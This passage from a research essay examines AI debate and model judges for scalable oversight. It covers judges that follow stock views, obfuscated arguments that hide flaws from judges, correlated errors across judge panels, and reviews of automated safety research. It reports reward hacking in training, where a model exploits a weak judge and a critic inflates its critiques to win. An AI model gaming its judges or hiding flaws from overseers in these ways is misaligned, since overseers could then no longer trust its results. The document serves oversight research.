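Because the models already knew most of the answers, Carro and colleagues also gave them a general belief in the prompt. Half the time this belief was true, and half the time it was false, such as that nobody had managed to build reliable supersonic aircraft. These are the percentages of narrower questions that the judges answered correctly before and after the debate:

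| Judge | With a true general belief | With a false general belief |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91 → 93 | 13 → 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86 → 99 | 17 → 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99 → 100 | 6 → 8 |
| GPT-4o | 90 → 95 | 18 → 27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97 → 100 | 4 → 20 |
| People (own beliefs) | 62 → 70 | 20 → 44 |

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 moved further towards whatever belief they had received, although Claude's changes were small enough that they could be due to chance. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro partly corrected a false belief, and Gemini 3 Flash barely moved. Consultancy instead moved Claude Sonnet 4 away from the belief it had received. Its accuracy fell from 92% to 75% when the belief was true and rose from 11% to 21% when the belief was false, so the model seems to have deferred to whoever was arguing.

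When GPT-5.2 started from its own views, it corrected 43% of its mistakes, so its result with an assigned perspective doesn't necessarily mean that hearing the other side makes it more stubborn. The prompt told judges to answer authentically from the assigned perspective, but also to revise that perspective if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the judges may have treated these instructions as contradictory.

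The debates could also have made it easier for a model to play its assigned role. Each debater had to argue from one of the two general beliefs, so the transcript made it obvious which answer went with which belief. A model trying to stay in character would then choose the matching answer more reliably, whether its assigned belief was true or false, and GPT-5.2 did so in both cases. The results for assigned beliefs are therefore weaker evidence about how a model treats its own views.

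### Reading an argument without checking it

Debate might also fail because a judge understands an objection but doesn't check whether it is right. Elasky and colleagues studied this with programming problems and logic puzzles. One model proposed an answer, another could agree or disagree with it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. Unlike in most debate experiments, no model was assigned a view to defend.

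Debate beat consultancy for three of the five model combinations, by 7 to 16 points on macro F1. Gemini 3 Flash improved when judging Gemini 3.1 Pro, for instance, but gpt-oss-20B didn't improve significantly when judging gpt-oss-120B. Where debate worked, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check.

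In the other two combinations, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge checked the answer much less often once a critic joined in. The judge tended to summarise the critic's disagreement as testimony, which resembles Claude Opus 4's mistake on the Aunt Dahlia critique. The researchers present their explanation as a hypothesis because they had only five combinations.

Debate could also correct a judge's general tendency to accept or reject answers. Most of the benefit for Gemini 3 Flash came from rejecting wrong answers it would otherwise have accepted. Claude Opus 4.5 tended to reject answers when it had no transcript, and its biggest change with debate was accepting more right answers.

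Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. One independent critique provided nearly all of the benefit, which is some evidence against the premise that repeated challenge exposes lies. The debaters in this study had no training in debate, though, and trained ones might make better use of later rounds.

The evidence so far suggests that in people, debate weakens wrong prior views more than right ones, although most people who start out wrong stay wrong. The stronger models seem to behave similarly when they judge from their own views, but they made too few mistakes for a precise comparison. Claude Sonnet 4 mostly kept its views, right or wrong. When models are assigned a false belief, the effect of debate varies by model, and debate can even strengthen the belief. For the small open models, the order of the arguments can matter more than the judge's initial belief.

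## What topic-driven judging would do to scalable oversight

Nobody has measured how often a model judge follows the stock view of a topic instead of the arguments it is judging. A simple mathematical model can still show how much this would matter and how often it would have to happen to do serious damage.

### A judge that sometimes follows the stock view

This model is an illustration and its numbers are invented. Each question has two sides, and one of them is correct. With probability $s$, the judge picks the side that fits the stock view, whatever the arguments are. Otherwise it assesses the arguments and picks the correct side with probability $a$. So

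$$
P(\text{correct side wins}) =
\begin{cases}
s + (1-s)a & \text{if the stock view is right} \\
(1-s)a & \text{if the stock view is wrong}
\end{cases}
$$

With $a = 0.9$ and $s = 0.5$, the judge's accuracy is 0.95 when the stock view is right and 0.45 when it is wrong. If the stock view is right on 80% of questions, the judge's average accuracy is $0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.45 = 0.85$.

A judge with 85% accuracy sounds useful. But where the stock view is wrong, the wrong side wins more often than the right one. That happens whenever $(1-s)a < \tfrac{1}{2}$, which rearranges to

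$$
s > 1 - \frac{1}{2a}
$$

or about 0.44 when $a = 0.9$. A judge that never made a mistake when assessing arguments would have a threshold of 0.5. Beyond that, better reasoning about the arguments can't help unless it also makes the judge fall back on the stock view less often.

Average accuracy is a poor measure of $s$. In this example, a judge that always assesses the arguments scores 90% and one that never does scores 80%. If the stock view were right on 90% of questions, every value of $s$ would give the same score. Measuring accuracy separately on questions where the stock view is right and questions where it is wrong is more informative, because the difference between the two accuracies is exactly $s$.

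We can apply this calculation to the debate experiments. In the study by Carro and colleagues, participants who had read a debate were right 70% of the time if they held a true general belief about the topic and 44% if they held a false one. Treating those beliefs as stock views gives $s \approx 0.26$ and $a \approx 0.59$, so $s$ is above the threshold of about 0.16 for that value of $a$. The estimate is crude because participants with false beliefs may also have been worse at following the debates.

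$s$ is fixed in the model, but a good opponent might lower it. A debater could point out that premise 1 of the Aunt Dahlia argument is only a report of a belief, which might lead the judge to check the premise instead of approving the usual objection. Debate would then help by getting the judge to look at the argument at all.

### When the judge reads the argument but can't find the flaw

Debate has another known weakness that is easy to confuse with this one. Barnes and Christiano call it the *obfuscated arguments problem*. In their experiments with human debaters and judges, reported in *Debate update*, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that nobody could locate, even though both debaters knew the conclusion was wrong.

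Their simplest example is about RSA-2048, a very large number from a factoring challenge. An honest debater argues that it has prime factors because a reliable mathematical test shows that it isn't prime. A dishonest debater picks some number $X$ and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below $X$ and none above it, so it has none. At least one of those claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without knowing roughly where the factors are. The dishonest debater can likewise claim that some step in the honest proof is wrong but nobody can say which.

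Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a real judge, because the two arguments look so different. But they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they studied, and couldn't find a way to distinguish them from honest ones. To build one, a debater picks a plausible sub-claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong, then defends that sub-claim in the same way. After enough repetitions, the debater has either arrived at something true or collected enough false assumptions to support the answer.

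In the illustration's terms, an obfuscated argument lowers $a$ towards chance, even if $s$ is zero. The failed Aunt Dahlia critique is different, because its argument has two premises that anyone can check, and Claude Opus 4 still endorsed the familiar diagnosis. A fix for obfuscated arguments may therefore do nothing for topic-driven judging, and vice versa.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) makes theoretical progress on obfuscation with a protocol for two debaters, Alice and Bob. Alice breaks a claim into sub-claims. Bob either wins the debate by showing that her breakdown is too fragile or picks a sub-claim to contest. They repeat this until a person can judge the remaining sub-claim directly.

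Suppose a claim counts as true if most papers in a field are correct and support it. Alice says that two thirds do. If the claim is actually false, at most half of them do, so she has misreported at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob picks a paper at random from those she listed as supporting the claim, and his chance of finding a misreported one is at least

$$
\frac{1/6}{2/3} = \frac{1}{4}
$$

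With ten picks, Bob would catch her about 94% of the time. If Alice instead says that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim, a single false report could reverse the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. Under the protocol, she can't rely on such a narrow majority.

The saving grows with the number of levels. If each claim splits into 99 sub-claims, three levels produce about 970,000 final sub-claims. If Bob has a one-in-four chance of success at each level, each run has at least a 1-in-64 chance of finding a false final sub-claim, so about 190 runs give him a 95% chance of finding one.

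*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) had already introduced a stability requirement of this sort, and it acknowledges that the requirement rules out some correct but delicate arguments. Its guarantee held on average over many questions, whereas Li and colleagues' guarantee holds for each question. They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box. These results are all mathematical, and Li and colleagues didn't test their protocol on models.

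These proofs also take the judge's verdicts on the smallest questions as given. If a judge reliably but wrongly says that premise 1 contains a moral claim, running the debate 190 times will repeat the mistake each time. Breaking the argument up might still help, and this would be easy to test. A question like "Could Aunt Dahlia believe this and be wrong?" looks less like the is-ought debate, so it might not prompt the stock reply.

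Using debate to guarantee that a very capable system is safe remains hypothetical. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes how such a guarantee might work. The guarantee needs a protocol free of obfuscated arguments, and many of the details depend on research that nobody had yet done.

### Training on the judge's verdicts

Developers can also use a judge's verdicts as rewards, and training magnifies small differences in reward. Suppose a model answers each two-sided question many times and is rewarded when the judge picks its answer. If training works perfectly, the model ends up always giving the answer that wins more often. With $a = 0.9$ and a stock view that is right on 80% of questions, the illustration gives:

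| $s$ | Judge's accuracy | Correct side's win rate where the stock view is wrong | Trained model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| 0.4 | 86% | 54% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 85% | 45% | 80% |
| 0.8 | 82% | 18% | 80% |

As $s$ rises from 0.4 to 0.5, the judge gets one point worse, but the trained model gets twenty points worse. Training averages out the judge's mistakes below the threshold, but above it the model learns to give the stock view every time.

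The cliff depends on the assumption that the judge can treat the same question differently each time it reads it, sometimes following the stock view and sometimes assessing the arguments. Suppose instead that it always follows the stock view on half the questions and never on the rest. The trained model would then be wrong on half of the 20% of questions where the stock view is wrong, so its accuracy would be 90%, and there would be no threshold. Real judges probably fall between these two cases.

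Experiments confirm that a model can learn to exploit a judge's errors during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on maths problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. When the judge saw only the model's solutions, the reward kept rising while the model's accuracy fell, and the judge got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is *reward hacking*, in which a model earns reward by exploiting flaws in how the reward is measured.

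Kenton and colleagues then added a critic, the same model trained to persuade the judge that the solution was wrong. The judge stayed accurate for much longer. The model's peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. They care more that accuracy stayed near its peak than about the higher peak, because without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training.

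The critic could hack the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew longer until it won on almost every problem. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this but left less room for a careful explanation.

It isn't clear how far this result carries over to topic-driven judging. There are few stock opinions about maths problems, so the model had to discover the judge's weaknesses by trial and error. It wouldn't have to discover stock views that way, because they are already in its training text. The critic's incentives are also worse here, because it is rewarded for winning. If the correct answer is unconventional and the judge favours the stock objection, training will teach the critic to raise it.

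Judges that reason before giving a verdict are somewhat more reliable. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained with small Qwen judges all reached very high rewards. When a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, scored the results, its scores fell sharply for models trained with non-reasoning judges and declined less for those trained with reasoning judges. This comparison would not reveal any stock views that the small judges and gpt-oss-120b share.

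Training on model judges' verdicts is the least hypothetical of these uses, because developers already do it. Using such verdicts to train philosophical or strategic reasoning is a newer idea. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes it as a natural next step and predicts that reward hacking will be a major challenge.

### Panels that share a stock reply

An obvious response is to take a majority vote of several judges. If nine judges are each right 85% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 99.4% of the time.

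Now suppose that all nine behave like the judge with $s = 0.5$ and have the same stock view. Where that view is right, the majority is almost always right too. Where it is wrong, each judge is right 45% of the time and the majority only 38%. The panel's overall accuracy is about

$$
0.8 \times 1.00 + 0.2 \times 0.38 \approx 0.88
$$

which is three points better than one judge. Adding more judges makes the panel less accurate where the stock view is wrong, because each new voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

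Studies of real panels find large overlaps in errors. They summarise a panel of $k$ judges by its effective size, the number of independent judges that would provide as much information:

$$
n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\rho}}
$$

where $\bar{\rho}$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member and roughly 94% if the errors had been independent. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

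Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. Cleverer ways of combining the votes mostly failed, and the best reliable method recovered 11% of the lost accuracy.

Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining mistakes overlap more. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time on the main benchmark, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as expected by chance. Neither choosing judges from different companies nor adjusting for question difficulty reduced the overlap much.

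Adding five small open models to six frontier ones doubled the panel's effective size, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, less than the 93.3% for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone.

Neither study shows that the shared mistakes were stock replies. They could come from other habits, such as the tendency of Kohli's judges to see contradictions that most people didn't. Still, models from different companies converge on the same arguments, so their judgements of arguments are probably not independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a judge may mark a wrong answer as right because it would have given the same answer. Similarly, a judge could accept a stock objection because it would have raised the same one.

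Deliberation and alternative voting methods have helped panels of people more than panels of models. Carro and colleagues found that weighted voting raised human panels' accuracy from 46% to 65%, while no method significantly improved panels of models. In panels of similar models, outnumbered judges were more likely to abandon a right answer than to correct a wrong one, while the reverse was true in more diverse panels.

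### Reviewing safety research written by models

Some researchers hope that models will do much of the research needed to make later models safe. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts research by how people can evaluate it. Some work aims to improve a metric, some is ordinary science with experiments and proofs, and some is conceptual, like the questions in LMCA. Conceptual work is the hardest to check, and a reviewer's stock views would do the most harm there.

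An illustration in which the stock view is right 80% of the time probably overstates how well a topic-driven judge would review new ideas. A new argument is most valuable when the accepted view is wrong, and in those cases the judge sides with the truth only 45% of the time. The same judge would also overrate a weak paper with a familiar conclusion.

It would also be hard to check a model's report that a paper has overlooked nothing, because a person can't easily tell whether the model reviewed the paper thoroughly or only recited the standard objections. If the model reports that the paper has overlooked a particular consideration, a person can usually see whether that is true.

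*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that such errors could produce a convincing but badly wrong assessment of whether a new model is safe, even if no model is trying to deceive anyone. Part of the problem is combining evidence from different papers. Suppose ten papers support the claim that a model is safe, each with a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten rest on one doubtful assumption, it could be as high as 20%. A reviewer that accepts the assumption because everyone in the field does would approve all ten.

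One reason to rely on models anyway is that their agreement with experts on LMCA has risen steadily. Cooper and colleagues expect that once models do this kind of work as well as experts, their output could far exceed what people produce unaided. How soon that happens relative to the arrival of dangerous capabilities could matter a great deal. Drawing out the ability also seems to take little data, since the fine-tuned Qwen judge needed only a few hundred rated critiques to close about half of its gap to a much stronger model.

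Carlsmith adds that automating experimental safety research could help with conceptual research too, because automated researchers could run huge numbers of tests on oversight methods. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports experimental progress on ten failures that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure, but warns that the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

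Supporters can fairly point out that human reviewers rely on stock views too. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted without good evidence. A model reviewer that follows the accepted view half the time might be no worse than a tired professor, and it can read far more papers.

This is a good reason to compare models with real reviewers instead of ideal ones, but it doesn't settle the matter. Physicists eventually ran experiments that counted against the aether, but safety researchers may not get that chance, because an overly optimistic assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone notices the mistake. People's errors also seem to overlap less than models' do. Kohli estimates that a panel of human annotators is worth about twice as many independent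 votes as the panel of models, though the estimate treats the annotators as interchangeable.

Bowkis and colleagues also expect models to make errors that people are bad at catching, partly because training on human approval removes the errors people notice. They worry about "alien" mistakes that no person would make. Topic-driven errors would instead be familiar, since people wrote the stock replies many times before any model did. A human reviewer who knows the same literature may find a stock reply just as convincing, which makes human review a weaker check on these errors than it first appears.

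The optimists have better measurements, but the doubts are about new ideas and about what happens after a model is trained to get high scores from the judge. LMCA covers neither, because it contains critiques that experts could rate and nobody had trained a model in this way. No published result settles either doubt, so using models as the main reviewers of conceptual safety research is still a proposal. In the early stage of automation that Bowkis and colleagues describe, people still make the overall safety judgement.

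### What the remedies have achieved

The critic in Kenton and colleagues' experiment has the strongest evidence because it protected a judge during actual training, but only in maths. Training a judge on expert ratings might reduce topic-driven judging directly if the data included many stock replies that fail, though nobody has checked this. Writing one rubric per question made judges only modestly more consistent.

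Hossain and colleagues recommend keeping a small set of trusted examples to estimate how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share. They also used such examples to choose between voting methods. On eight outside datasets, their system chose an ordinary majority vote every time, so it protected against choosing a worse method but did not improve on majority voting.

A trusted set could reveal topic-driven judging only if it contained cases where the stock view is wrong. In the illustration, about 20 of 100 ordinary questions would be such cases. A judge with $s = 0.5$ would get around 9 of the 20 right, clearly fewer than the 18 for a judge that always assessed the arguments. Telling $s = 0.4$ from $s = 0.5$ would take a couple of hundred such cases, and the table of training outcomes suggests that this difference could matter a lot.

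Bowkis and colleagues suggest drawing such cases from research finished after a model's training data ends, so that the answer is known but the model can't have read it. They also suggest using tasks that only specialists can judge, and they propose having one team hide errors in a body of research while another team, with a model's help, tries to find them. To test for topic-driven judging, the most useful cases would be finished projects whose results went against what the field expected, each paired with a flawed paper that reached the expected conclusion.
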